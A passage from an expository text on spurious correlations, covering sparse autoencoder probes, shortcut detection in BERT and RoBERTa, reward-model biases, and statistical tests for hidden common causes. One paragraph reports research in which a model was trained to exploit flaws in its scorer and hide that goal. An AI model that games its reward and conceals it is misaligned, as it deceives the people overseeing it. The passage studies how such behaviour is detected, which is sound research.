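Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared this approach with simpler ones on 113 classification tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines. They trained some probes directly on a language model's internal features, using five standard methods, and others on the same features after a sparse autoencoder had rewritten them. For each task they picked the probe that did best on validation data and scored it on separate test data. Including the autoencoder probes among the candidates made the average result slightly worse. The autoencoder probes also didn't help when data were scarce or labels unreliable, and in eight tests on altered inputs, such as translated text, they often did worse than a standard method.

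The autoencoder did expose a shortcut. In a collection of texts by people and by ChatGPT, a single entry separated the two with an AUC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to punctuation. The researchers checked the texts and found that ChatGPT's were more likely to end in a full stop, while those by people were more likely to end in a space. They made the same discovery with an ordinary probe by looking at which words and symbols it responded to most.

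The labels were sometimes misleading. An entry that recognised Italian subjects almost perfectly was labelled "names of researchers and scientific authors". Another, labelled "mentions of living rooms", had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on French ones, because it didn't respond to the French phrase at all. Its label was roughly right but didn't show that the entry worked only for some languages.

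Kantamneni and colleagues also tried removing entries on three tasks where the inputs had changed. They started with eight entries per task and had a language model rank them by relevance. Keeping only the most relevant entry raised the AUC by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, while the third needed all eight. These gains were much smaller than the losses from the change of inputs, so entries irrelevant to the task were not the main problem.

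However, some evidence suggests that examining a model's internals can reveal things that simple methods miss. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic trained a language model to exploit known flaws in the system that scored it, and to hide that it was doing so. Simple methods that used only the model's inputs and outputs didn't uncover this goal, but a sparse autoencoder had an entry, related to reinforcement learning, that was active when the model exploited the flaws. The researchers already knew what they had trained the model to do, though, and they say they don't know whether the entry would have helped someone who didn't.

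### Correlations in the data and correlations in use

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) reports the most thorough recent test of what a language model relies on. The test was designed to find suspicious patterns automatically and then check which of them a trained model used. Its main dataset, MNLI, contains pairs of sentences, and the model has to decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither.

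They first showed a language model samples from 5,000 sentence pairs, without the answers, and asked it to propose superficial patterns. Each pattern was a line of code that returns true or false for any pair, such as whether the second sentence contains a negation. They kept the patterns that correlated with one of the answers in one part of the data and again in another part, after correcting for the number of comparisons. Ten patterns remained, some of them already well known. For example, pairs that share many words tend to be labelled as implications, and pairs with a negation tend to be labelled as contradictions.

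To find out whether a model used a pattern, they first checked whether it gave the associated answer too often on pairs where that answer was wrong. Then they had a language model rewrite each pair to remove the pattern without changing how the two sentences were related. They used the line of code to confirm that the pattern was gone and a second language model to check the meaning. In a manual check of 100 edited pairs, 94 still had the correct answer. They counted a pattern as used if removing it clearly lowered the probability that the model being tested gave to the associated answer.

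The tests used two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, because earlier research had established which patterns these models use. BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa used six. The results were the same in three training runs. Three patterns associated with contradiction affected BERT but not RoBERTa, although both had trained on the same data. Neither model used one of the strongest patterns, "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second. The odds of a contradiction were ten times as high with this pattern as without it. The strength of a correlation in the training data therefore doesn't reliably show whether a particular model has learned it.

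Film reviews provided a check on the method. Words of praise go with good reviews because they express the verdict. Thirteen such patterns were common enough to test in two collections of reviews, and according to the method, BERT relied on none of them. We should expect this result if the method works. The edits had to preserve the verdict, so they would replace one word of praise with another, and a model that responds to praise in general would give the same answer. However, the result comes from a single model trained once.

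Ravuru and Srivastava then used the confirmed patterns to repair the models. On a test where shared words are misleading, the best repair raised BERT's accuracy from 52.4% to 65.0%. On a collection of online comments, where the task was to detect abuse, the method found patterns that mention six of the eight demographic groups labeled in the dataset, without seeing those labels. A simpler search for suspicious single words found only insults. Retraining BERT's last layer with the new patterns raised its accuracy on the group of comments it handled worst from 59.0% to 71.8%, about as high as an earlier study achieved with labels written by people.

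Another repair let through more innocent comments about all eight groups than a version of it based on single words did, but it also missed more abuse aimed at each group.

The method can find only patterns that fit into a line of code, so it misses differences in topic or style. Because the edits tend to remove several patterns at once, the measured effect of each pattern is an upper limit on its actual effect.

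### Unintended preferences in reward models

Chatbot developers face this problem in their reward models. A reward model scores a chatbot's answers, and training adjusts the chatbot to get higher scores. The reward model is trained on people's choices between pairs of answers, so it can learn to favor any feature correlated with being chosen. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five strong reward models and found that they still had unwanted preferences related to length, flattery and overconfidence. It also identified new ones for the style of particular chatbots and for the order of the answers.

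*Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) describes a search for preferences that nobody had thought of. The search studied Skywork-V2-8B, which led a widely used ranking of reward models at the time. A language model read scored answers and proposed features that might raise the score. Other language models rewrote answers to add or remove each feature while changing as little else as possible. A feature was a candidate if the reward model preferred answers with the feature and a separate language model, acting as judge, preferred answers without it. The search then tried variations on the best candidates.

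Across 20 topics, the search produced 17 candidates, and ten passed a final test on new questions. The oddest was triple spaces between words, which raised the score of answers about politics. The search found it because one sampled answer happened to contain a typing error. Another was an unsourced quotation from a named official, which led the researchers to test invented details about made-up events. These details raised the score by 2.5 points on average, but the judge preferred the answers containing them only 16% of the time. For comparison, bold type added about 0.4 points on a broad mix of questions.

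Some preferences depended on the topic. Lists made almost no difference on the broad mix of questions but added 2.3 points when users asked for how-to guides, so a developer who tested only the broad mix would have missed this effect.

The search will also have missed some preferences. When Wang and colleagues planted a preference, the search usually found it only if some of the sampled answers had the preferred feature and others didn't. They also tried sparse autoencoders, with less success. *BiasReducer* (2026) reports better results with a related method that identifies which superficial features a reward model responds to and then adjusts only the model's final scoring layer. Across five reward models, the method improved scores on three robustness tests by an average of 7 to 18 percentage points and beat two methods that retrain the model.

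Researchers can also look for unwanted preferences in the human choices before training a reward model on them. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) applied sparse autoencoders to seven collections of these choices. On LMArena, a website where users compare chatbots, an answer with headings, lists and bold type was 19 percentage points more likely to win than one without, after accounting for length. An answer that refused the request was 31 points less likely to win.

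Movva and colleagues note that they can't be sure these features caused the users' choices, and that a model can learn them either way. Users may like headings, or better chatbots may both give better answers and use more headings, which would make the chatbot's quality a common cause of the headings and the users' choices. In the second case, if a reward model trained on these choices learned to reward headings, a chatbot that learned to add them would get higher scores without giving better answers.

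## Tests of whether a correlation has a common cause

Records of which chatbot answers people chose can't show whether people like headings or whether better chatbots use more of them. The same problem arises with any two correlated variables, and collecting more cases may not solve it.

Suppose X and Y together follow a bell-shaped (normal) distribution. Each has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.6. At least three causal structures would produce such data:

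| Structure | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| X causes Y | Random | 0.6X + noise with variance 0.64 |
| Y causes X | 0.6Y + noise with variance 0.64 | Random |
| A hidden Z causes both | √0.6 Z + noise with variance 0.4 | √0.6 Z + noise with variance 0.4 |

In the last row, Z has a correlation of √0.6, or about 0.77, with each variable. The averages, variances and correlation determine a normal distribution of two variables, so all three structures produce the same distribution, and even a billion cases could not distinguish them. We also couldn't tell how strongly Z acts on each variable, because correlations of 0.9 and 0.67 also multiply to about 0.6.

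Other kinds of data can contain a clue about which variable is the cause. Suppose you roll two dice, and X is the number on the first die and Y is the total. Whatever X is, Y exceeds it by a number from 1 to 6, all equally likely. But the range of possible values for X depends on Y. If Y is 2, X must be 1, but if Y is 7, X could be any number from 1 to 6. So "cause plus independent noise" describes these data only if X is the cause. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) lists curved relationships and noise that isn't normal among the sources of such clues. *Detecting Unobserved Confounders* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2026) uses curved relationships to test for a hidden common cause. The test fits two versions of a flexible regression, and the paper proves that, with unlimited data, their coefficients agree exactly when there is no such cause.

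No method of this kind can distinguish the three structures in the table, because all three produce the same data. Other tests need more variables, more settings or outside knowledge.

### Measuring the proposed cause

The most direct test is to measure the proposed common cause and check whether it screens off the two effects, so that their correlation disappears once we fix its value. In the normal example, the correlation that remains after fixing Z is

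(0.6 − √0.6 × √0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 0

If only 80% of the variance in our measurement comes from Z and the rest is random error, the measurement accounts for only 0.48 of the 0.6, and the remaining correlation is (0.6 − 0.48) / (1 − 0.48), or 0.23. *COSMOS-E*, a guide for researchers who combine the results of observational studies, warns that statistical adjustment often fails to remove all of the correlation due to a common cause.

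A remaining correlation of 0.23 could mean that X also affects Y, that there is a second common cause, or that we measured Z badly. Measuring Z twice helps to tell these apart. If the errors are independent, the two measurements will have a correlation of 0.8, so we know how much of their variance is real and can correct the calculation. If Z is the only reason X and Y are correlated, the remaining correlation will be close to zero after the correction.

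We can also miss a real remaining correlation. With 100 cases, an ordinary significance test would fail to detect a correlation of 0.23 more than a third of the time. Even a candidate that passes perfectly may be an intermediate step between X and Y rather than their common cause, as rain was between air pressure and the empty terrace.

This test works only if somebody has thought of the cause and recorded it. In *Confounder Detection via Treatment Intent*, Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2026) propose a way to find causes missing from the records. A matching procedure picks pairs of patients who were treated differently, and a doctor who makes such treatment decisions compares them and explains the difference in treatment. The reason may be something the records don't include, such as how ill a patient looked. The researchers also found strong evidence that intensive care records omit common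 causes of treatment and outcome.

### How strong the common cause would have to be

We can check whether a proposed common cause is strong enough to produce the whole correlation, even with only rough figures for it. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues used this reasoning in 1959 against the idea that an inherited trait caused both smoking and lung cancer. If smokers got lung cancer nine times as often as non-smokers and smoking had no effect, the trait would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers.

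To see why, suppose that a feature has no effect on an outcome but that some trait multiplies the risk of the outcome by r. Let p₁ be the share of people with the trait among those who have the feature, and p₀ the share among those who don't. The ratio of the two groups' risks is then

RR = (1 + p₁(r − 1)) / (1 + p₀(r − 1))

This can't exceed r, no matter how unevenly the trait is spread, or p₁/p₀, no matter how dangerous the trait is. Cornfield's condition is that r and p₁/p₀ must both be at least as large as the observed risk ratio.

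A proposed common cause can meet the condition and still explain only part of a correlation. Suppose that borrowers with old phones are twice as likely to miss a payment as other borrowers, and a developer proposes low income as the common cause. Of the borrowers with old phones, 60% have low incomes, compared with 20% of the others, and borrowers with low incomes are three times as likely to miss a payment. Both ratios are 3, which is above 2. But by the formula, low income alone would make borrowers with old phones only 2.2/1.4, or 1.57, times as likely to miss a payment, so it explains only part of the difference.

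The E-value is a stricter threshold. If a common cause has a ratio of B₁ with the feature and B₂ with the outcome, the largest risk ratio it can produce by itself is B₁B₂ / (B₁ + B₂ − 1). Two ratios of 3 can therefore produce at most 9/5, or 1.8. If we set B₁ and B₂ equal and work out how large they must be, we get

E-value = RR + √(RR(RR − 1))

To fully explain a risk ratio of 2 between two variables, a common cause linked equally to both would need a risk ratio of 2 + √2, or about 3.41, with each. If its link to one were weaker, its link to the other would have to be stronger. With a ratio of 2.5 for one, for example, it would need 6 for the other.

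| Observed risk ratio | E-value |
|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.69 |
| 1.5 | 2.37 |
| 2 | 3.41 |
| 9 | 17.49 |

Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced the E-value in 2016, according to *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies*, which also explains how to adapt it. Before calculating the E-value, we invert a risk ratio below 1, and we take the square root of an odds ratio if the outcome is common (15% of cases or more). *Sensitivity analysis for causality in observational studies for regulatory science* describes the E-value as a generalisation of Cornfield's analysis. *The impossible confounder*, on COVID-19 vaccines, uses a looser version, which requires only that the two ratios multiply to at least the observed one. Two ratios of 1.41 would meet that requirement for a risk ratio of 2, but together they can't produce a risk ratio above 1.09.

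Epidemiologists usually welcome a high E-value because it makes a hidden common cause less likely and direct causation more likely as the explanation. For a developer, a high E-value makes it harder to attribute a correlation to a common cause. The E-value doesn't show whether a strong enough cause exists, and several causes may be strong enough together even if none is alone. *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values* therefore recommends that researchers name possible causes and compare the E-value with the strength of measured factors. It also recommends reporting the E-value for the confidence interval. If a risk ratio of 2 has an interval from 1.3 to 3.1, the E-value for the lower end is only 1.92.

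### Four effects of one hidden cause

If a hidden cause has at least four measured effects, we can test for it without measuring it. Charles Spearman began this line of work in 1904 with school marks in Classics, French, English and mathematics, which he thought all depended on general intelligence. Suppose that such a hidden factor has a correlation of 0.9 with the marks in Classics, 0.8 with French, 0.7 with English and 0.6 with mathematics, and that nothing else links the marks. The correlation between any two subjects is then the product of their correlations with the factor, such as 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 for Classics and French. There are three ways to split the four subjects into pairs:

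| Pairs | Product of the two correlations |
|---|---|
| Classics–French and English–mathematics | 0.72 × 0.42 = 0.3024 |
| Classics–English and French–mathematics | 0.63 × 0.48 = 0.3024 |
| Classics–mathematics and French–English | 0.54 × 0.56 = 0.3024 |

The products are equal because each is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 in a different order. This equality is the tetrad condition. If Latin also helped pupils directly with French and raised the correlation between the two subjects to 0.82, the first product would be 0.3444 and the other two would stay the same.

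The test needs four variables because three would have only three correlations, and we could nearly always choose three strengths to fit them. Four variables have six correlations but only four strengths, so there may be no strengths that fit them all. A developer can use the outcome and three features thought to share its cause.

Other structures also satisfy the condition. If the marks in Classics themselves influenced the other three, the products would be equal without any hidden cause. We could detect this by holding the Classics mark fixed, which would remove the correlations among the other subjects. If a hidden factor were the cause, French and English would still have a correlation of 0.20. In a harder case, from *Learning Measurement Models for Unobserved Variables* (2012), three variables depend on one hidden cause and the fourth depends on another. The products are equal however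 the two causes are related, because the fourth variable looks like a weaker effect of the first cause. If the fourth variable is the outcome, the test can't show that it has the same cause as the features.

The condition also assumes straight-line relationships. Ying, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show in *A generalized tetrad constraint for testing conditional independence given a latent variable* that the products can differ even when the hidden cause is the only source of the correlations, if its effect on two of the variables is curved. In another example, one variable changes how strongly the hidden cause affects a second, yet the products match exactly. Their test allows for curves by transforming two of the variables so that the hidden cause affects them in the same way as a third. It then checks whether all three have the same expected value at each level of the fourth.

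Their results supported a single common factor behind four tests of spatial ability, and another behind people's attitudes to four kinds of dishonesty in the World Values Survey. The results don't prove that these factors exist, because the new test can also miss violations. Wang (2020) proved in *Causal Clustering for 1-Factor Measurement Models on Data with Various Types* that the original condition also holds for some yes-or-no variables and some mixtures of data types.

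### Searching for patterns of independence

Variables that affect only one of two correlated things can also reveal a hidden common cause. Suppose we record four things about the town where the teacher takes the bus when it rains, but not the weather: whether the teacher's bicycle has a puncture, whether the teacher takes the bus, whether the café's terrace is empty, and whether the café has a half-price offer. The terrace is more often empty on days when the teacher takes the bus. On days with a puncture, the teacher takes the bus more often but the terrace is no emptier than usual, so taking the bus doesn't empty the terrace. The half-price offer fills the terrace but doesn't change how the teacher travels, so an empty terrace doesn't make the teacher take the bus. Since neither influences the other, something we didn't record must influence both.

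Fast causal inference (FCI) is a search method that applies this reasoning to whole datasets. It starts by linking every pair of variables, then removes a link if the pair is independent, outright or with some other variables held fixed. It then uses the pattern of independence to add arrowheads, and leaves an end unmarked if the data don't determine whether an arrowhead belongs there. A link with arrowheads at both ends means that neither variable causes the other and that they share a hidden cause. If we had recorded only the bus and the terrace, both ends of their link would stay unmarked.

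FCI assumes that variables are independent because of the causal structure and not because two effects happen to cancel out. It also depends on many separate statistical tests, and any of them can go wrong in a limited sample. *FoundCause* (2026), which introduces a pretrained model for the same task, reports how well FCI and two trained models find pairs with a hidden common cause. The scores are F1, which is high only if a method finds most of the true pairs and raises few false alarms:

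| Variables hidden from the method | FCI | FoundCause | CDFM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those with at least two effects, in five partly simulated networks | 0.202 | 0.152 | 0.126 |
| A random 15%, in 14 benchmark datasets | 0.064 | 0.087 | 0.052 |

A score of 0.2 could mean that a method finds one in five of the true pairs and that four in five of the pairs it reports are wrong. FCI scores low partly because of its notation. If X causes Y and they also share a hidden cause, even a correct result shows only an arrow from X to Y, not the common cause. Still, results from methods that score this low are a poor basis for a developer's claim that two variables share a cause.

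### Negative controls

Suppose that people who take a daily vitamin pill have fewer heart attacks. We suspect that caution leads people both to take the pill and to look after their hearts, but nobody has measured how cautious they are. We can check whether pill-takers also have fewer traffic accidents, which caution could prevent but a vitamin pill couldn't plausibly prevent. If they do, taking the pill and having fewer heart attacks probably have a common cause, such as caution.

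Traffic accidents are a negative control here. According to *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026), the feature must not cause the control outcome, and the control outcome must share the suspected common causes with the outcome of interest. A control can also replace the feature, as long as the control doesn't affect the outcome. When knee X-rays predicted who avoided beer, avoiding beer was in effect a control outcome, because a knee doesn't show what somebody drinks, but the clinic can influence both the image and the answer.

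Nobody can test directly whether the control shares the right causes. If pill-takers had as many accidents as other people, they might still have healthier diets, which would lower their risk of heart disease but not of accidents. A control may also show no association because there are too few cases or because two biases cancel out. Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023) argue in *Negative controls* that the method can miss hidden causes or falsely indicate them. Researchers rarely explain why the control should share its biases with the variable of interest. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers in which only 4.3% did.

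Some researchers use dozens of controls instead of one. For example, a study might measure a feature's association with 50 outcomes that the feature can't affect. The average and spread of those associations show how far the study's results tend to be from zero when there is no effect. The researchers then compare the association of interest with that average and spread. This works only if the controls reflect the biases that matter for that association.

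### Natural experiments

Earlier we compared two hypothetical schools whose pupils produced the same pattern of scores. In the first, reading improved both spelling and general knowledge. In the second, spelling improved general knowledge. We could tell the schools apart with a natural experiment. Suppose a publisher has too few copies of a new spelling book and distributes them by lottery. The pupils who get one gain 2 points in spelling. Their general knowledge scores won't change in the first school, but will rise by 1 point on average in the second.

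This reasoning requires that the lottery affects the quiz only through spelling. If the new book is full of interesting facts, quiz scores will rise for a reason other than spelling. The lottery must also change spelling enough that any effect on the quiz would be noticeable.

A natural experiment can also change the proposed common cause. For example, the town's library might close for a year, so that pupils read less. If their spelling and quiz scores both then fall behind those in a neighbouring town, that is fairly direct evidence that reading influences both. Of the tests in this section, this one comes closest to showing that a particular common cause explains the correlation.

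Epidemiologists often use a method called Mendelian randomisation, which relies on children inheriting genetic variants largely by chance. Variants that raise body weight, for example, are mostly unrelated to habits and income. *Body Mass Index as an Example of a Negative Confounder* recommends the method for finding common causes that hide an effect. If X raises Y but a common cause pushes them in opposite directions, the two influences can cancel out, leaving no correlation to prompt a search for a cause.

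Comparing siblings is a weaker test. It controls for shared family background, but as *Are there non-linear relationships between alcohol consumption and long-term health?* notes, siblings also have experiences they don't share, and it may be hard to find enough siblings who differ in the feature. If someone has run an experiment, researchers can compare its results with observational data. *When Is Causal Inference Possible?* (2025) turns this into a formal test, in which a difference between the averages from a randomised trial and from observational data points to a hidden common cause. According to the paper, observational data alone can't test the assumption that there is no hidden common cause.

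### Stability across environments

Peters and colleagues proposed a test called invariant causal prediction, which compares data from different environments, such as hospitals, countries or years. It assumes that an outcome depends on its direct causes in the same way even when other things change. The developer fits a model to every possible set of features and tests whether its coefficients and errors are the same in every environment. Several sets may pass, so the developer keeps only the features that belong to all of them.

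Peters and colleagues examined data on gene activity, some of it from experiments in which biologists had disabled other genes. The activity of one gene, YMR321C, varied more in those experiments than in ordinary conditions. The difference was no longer significant once they accounted for the activity of a second gene, YPL273W, so the second gene is a plausible cause of the first gene's activity.

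If the developer tests each set at the 5% level, the chance of reporting any feature that isn't a direct cause is at most 5%. The basic version of this guarantee requires that no hidden variable influences both the outcome and its causes, and that the differences between environments don't act directly on the outcome. Peters and colleagues also describe a version that allows hidden causes if the environments differ for unrelated reasons, as in a natural experiment.

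The environments must also differ enough. With only one environment, a model with no features passes the test, so the method identifies no causes. *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (2018) says that identifying all the causes usually requires very many environments or special assumptions, and that the test covers only the environments in the data.

A feature that predicts through a common cause can fail this test even if the cause acts in the same way everywhere. Suppose that in every class, one unit of reading adds one point to both spelling and quiz scores, as in our first school, and the noise in each score has a variance of 1. The school trains its model on two equally large classes, but reading varies more in the second. The best slope for predicting the quiz from spelling is 0.5 in the first class and 0.67 in the second, so the test rejects spelling. A model that used it anyway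 would learn a slope of 0.6 from the pooled data:

| Class | Variance of reading | Best slope | Error with slope 0.6 | Lowest possible error using spelling | Error when predicting the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First training class | 1 | 0.50 | 1.52 | 1.50 | 2 |
| Second training class | 2 | 0.67 | 1.68 | 1.67 | 3 |
| New class | 3 | 0.75 | 1.84 | 1.75 | 4 |

Using the rejected feature would more than halve the error in the new class. The test correctly shows that the slope isn't constant, but a feature can still be useful when its slope varies a good deal. Machlanski and colleagues similarly point out that a non-causal feature may keep its advantage after a small change of setting.

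The method is also impractical for images and text, which don't come with a short list of features. Even 30 features can form over a billion different sets. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, adapted the idea to neural networks. Suppose 80% of the cows photographed in one country stand on green pasture, and 90% in another. A network trained on the pooled photographs would learn to use the pasture to recognise cows. If the developer keeps the two countries' photographs separate, the difference between the percentages shows that the link between cows and pasture isn't stable. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for an internal description of the images for which the same final classification step works best in every environment (here, each country).

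This is hard to compute exactly, so Arjovsky and colleagues proposed a simplified version. For each environment, let R(f) be the average error of a model with output f. The training procedure minimises the sum, over all environments, of

R(f) + λ × [slope of R(w × f) at w = 1]²

The number w scales all the outputs up or down. If scaling them would lower the error in some environment, the slope there isn't zero and the model incurs a penalty. The developer chooses the penalty's weight, λ. According to *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021), the main theorem guarantees stability in all environments if the models are linear and the training environments are diverse enough.

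Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, showed that the simplified version can backfire. They studied a task with two clues, the shape of a handwritten digit and its colour. In one version, shape agreed with the correct answer 75% of the time in both training environments, and colour 90% of the time in one and 80% in the other. Ordinary training followed colour, and was wrong 90% of the time in a new environment where colour agreed with the answer only 10% of the time. IRM correctly learned to use shape. Then they made shape the better clue, at 90%, and set colour at 80% and 75%:

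| Training method | Error in the training environments | Error when colour agrees only 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.15 and 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Exact IRM | 0.18 and 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Simplified IRM | 0.15 and 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always predicting 0 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 |

Kamath and colleagues found that the simplified method relied on colour more than ordinary training did, even with unlimited data. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) proves that a nonlinear model can almost perfectly satisfy the method's objective and still rely on unstable features for most new inputs. IRM can also fail when there is a hidden common cause. It got the direction of a relationship wrong in the same simulation by Reddy and colleagues where ordinary training did.

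Results on real data are no better. IRM and similar methods need at least two training environments with enough data, and only eight of Nastl and Hardt's 16 prediction tasks had them. On those eight tasks, the methods typically did about as well as ordinary models restricted to causal features, which were less accurate than models with all the features. Invariant causal prediction didn't choose better features than the ones the researchers had listed as arguable causes.

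Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, argue that ordinary training often performs better because the stable features usually can't be identified from the available environments and may predict poorly. In their example of skin cancer in two groups of patients with different skin tones, one symptom differs between the groups but another may not. A model that uses only the causes of the disease ignores both symptoms, although the unchanged one would improve its predictions. In some tasks, as *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts* (2022) points out, the outcome may cause every feature, which would leave a causes-only model with no features to use.

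Kostin and colleagues studied whether a few labelled cases from the new setting are enough to choose between models. For linear models, the number of cases needed is inversely proportional to the difference in the models' errors. No algorithm can reliably choose with far fewer. When the errors are nearly equal, knowing the causes may not help, but choosing the wrong model does little harm.

### What each test rules out

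None of these tests can show that a common cause will act in the same way in a setting that nobody has observed. They rule out particular explanations, and only if their assumptions hold:

| Test | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring the candidate | That a well-measured candidate explains the whole correlation | Whether a candidate that passes is a common cause or a link in a chain |
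| Cornfield's condition and the E-value | That a weak candidate explains the whole correlation by itself | Whether a strong enough cause exists |
| Tetrad condition | That one hidden cause with straight-line effects explains all the correlations | What the cause is, and whether all four variables share it |
| FCI | That either variable causes the other, if the data include suitable further variables | What the hidden cause is, and whether there is one where X also causes Y |
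| Negative controls | That the feature's own effects explain all its correlations | Whether there are common causes that the control doesn't share |
| Natural experiment on the feature | That the feature has a large effect on the outcome | Which other source produces the correlation |
| Natural experiment on the candidate | That the candidate has a large effect on both variables, if either fails to respond | Whether it explains the whole correlation |
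| Invariance methods | That a relationship is the same in all the observed environments | Whether an unstable feature is still useful, and whether a stable one will remain so elsewhere |

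## How much a plausible explanation is worth

Few developers run all of these tests. More often, they find a correlation that holds up on held-out data and then suggest a plausible common cause, such as carefulness, which leads people both to pay their bills on time and to drive safely. Such an explanation is some evidence that the correlation isn't a coincidence, but the evidence is weaker the more easily someone could have thought of an equally good explanation for a coincidental correlation.

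### What a story adds to a test

Suppose a developer tests 10,000 features, of which 50 are truly related to the outcome. The test detects 80% of the related features and gives a false alarm for one unrelated feature in 1,000. About 40 of the related features and 10 of the 9,950 unrelated ones will pass, so about 80% of the findings are real.

The developer then asks a specialist to explain the findings and drops any that the specialist can't explain. If the specialist finds a plausible story for 90% of the true findings and half of the false ones, 36 true findings and 5 false ones remain. The developer has dropped four true findings along with five false ones, and the share of true findings has risen only to about 88%.

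The calculation is simpler in odds. Before the specialist's review, the odds that a finding was real were 4 to 1. A true finding is 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, times as likely to have a story as a false one, so a story raises the odds to 7.2 to 1. Everything depends on that ratio:

| Further requirement | True findings left | False findings left | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 10 | 80% |
| A story, available for 50% of false findings | 36 | 5 | 88% |
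| A story, available for 90% of false findings | 36 | 9 | 80% |
| A story, available for 5% of false findings | 36 | 0.5 | 99% |
| A second test on new data, with 5% false alarms | 32 | 0.5 | 98% |

The last row assumes that the second test also detects 80% of true relationships. Even with a lenient threshold, that test provides far stronger evidence than the specialist's review in the second row.

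The figures of 90% and 50% are assumptions, but it is surprisingly easy to explain something that isn't so. One image classifier, which researchers had trained to tell wolves from huskies, turned out to rely on snow in the background. The obvious explanation is that wolves live in snowy places. Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas, who study the law and ethics of automated decisions, discussed this example in a 2018 article. While writing it, they disagreed about which animal had been in the snow and had to look it up. They admit that the story would have been just as convincing the other way round. (Huskies, after all, pull sledges.)

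An explanation that would fit the opposite result equally well is no evidence for the result that occurred, but it may still help predict when a correlation will fail. In 2013, Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel reported that liking "Curly Fries" was one of the best predictors of high intelligence among Facebook likes. The computer scientist Jennifer Golbeck suggested that an intelligent person might have liked the page early on, after which it spread among friends, who tend to resemble one another. If the first person had been less intelligent, the same story would have explained the opposite correlation. But if the story is right, the correlation should fade once the page reaches a wider public.

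Language models could make plausible explanations nearly useless for screening out false findings. If a model can write a convincing explanation for 90% of the false findings and 90% of the true ones, requiring an explanation leaves the share of true findings unchanged at 80%.

### Mechanisms predicted in advance

An explanation usually counts for more if somebody gave it before seeing the result. An unrelated feature that passes a test by luck is equally likely to correlate positively or negatively with the outcome. A specialist who has seen the result can fit a story to either direction, but one who has to predict the direction beforehand will get it wrong for about half of these features. If the specialist in our example had written down the same stories in advance, and had got the direction right for all the true findings, 36 true findings and 2.5 false ones would remain, so about 94%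 would be real.

Knowledge of mechanisms can also narrow the search, which reduces the problem of multiple comparisons. Suppose the specialist picks 100 features before anyone looks at the data, and 20 of the 50 related features are among them. About 16 of those 20 will pass the test, along with an average of only 0.08 of the 80 unrelated ones, so over 99% of the findings will be real. However, the developer never tests the other 30 related features. The method works only because the specialist knows something about the subject, since 100 features chosen at random would include half a related feature on average, and the findings would be no more reliable than before.

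The greatest benefit of a proposed mechanism may be that it implies something besides the correlation it was proposed to explain. For example, if some drivers have more accidents because they neglect maintenance, the difference should be small among drivers of new cars. Investigators in the United States checked this when they tried to find out why credit records predict car-insurance claims.

### Credit records and car insurance

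In the 1990s, American insurers began using credit scores to decide what drivers should pay. A credit-based insurance score summarises things such as late payments, bankruptcies, how close a person's debts are to their credit limits, and how long they have had credit. Insurers use it to estimate how much customers' claims will cost, not to predict whether customers will pay their premiums.

Congress ordered the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, to study the practice. The FTC's *Credit-Based Insurance Scores* (2007) analysed policies from five insurers with a combined 27% of the market, and divided drivers into ten equal groups by score. For damage to other people's property, insurers paid out nearly twice as much on the group with the lowest scores as on the group with the highest. After the FTC accounted for age, driving history and other standard factors, the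 ratio was still 1.7. Drivers with low scores had more claims, but for most types of cover their claims were no larger on average.

The scores did little to predict whether any one driver would make a claim. The lowest-scoring group had more than twice as many claims for collision damage as the highest-scoring group, but still only 12 a year for every 100 cars.

The correlation was clearly not a coincidence. Earlier studies had found it too, and so did the FTC in a separate database of claims. A score that the agency built also predicted the claims of different people in a different period. Scores may lose predictive power as they age, since the correlation with collision claims was much weaker in the six months after the main study period.

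The FTC considered several reasons for the correlation. Prudent people might be careful with both their money and their cars. People in financial trouble might be distracted at the wheel, or might claim for small damage that others would pay for themselves. Drivers with low scores might put more miles on their cars, perhaps because more people share each one. They might also spend less on maintenance.

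The agency could test only the last of these. If poor maintenance were the main reason, the difference between low and high scores should nearly disappear for new cars, which haven't had time to deteriorate. Using data from 2000 and 2001, the FTC compared the cost of property damage claims for the lowest and highest groups:

| Model year of the car | Cost for the lowest scores ÷ cost for the highest |
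|---|---|
| 1992 or earlier | 1.81 |
| 1993 to 1996 | 1.64 |
| 1997 or later | 1.68 |

The ratio was slightly higher for the oldest cars, so maintenance may play a small part, but it can't be the main reason. We learned more from this modest test than from the plausibility of the original idea, because the test could show whether the idea was wrong, and the results mostly went against it.

The FTC's figures also count against the idea that people with low scores simply claim more readily. The correlation was strong for claims over damage to someone else's property, where the other person usually decides whether to claim, although the two may settle privately. If drivers with low scores had also sent in many small claims for damage that other drivers would have paid for out of pocket, their average claim should have been smaller.

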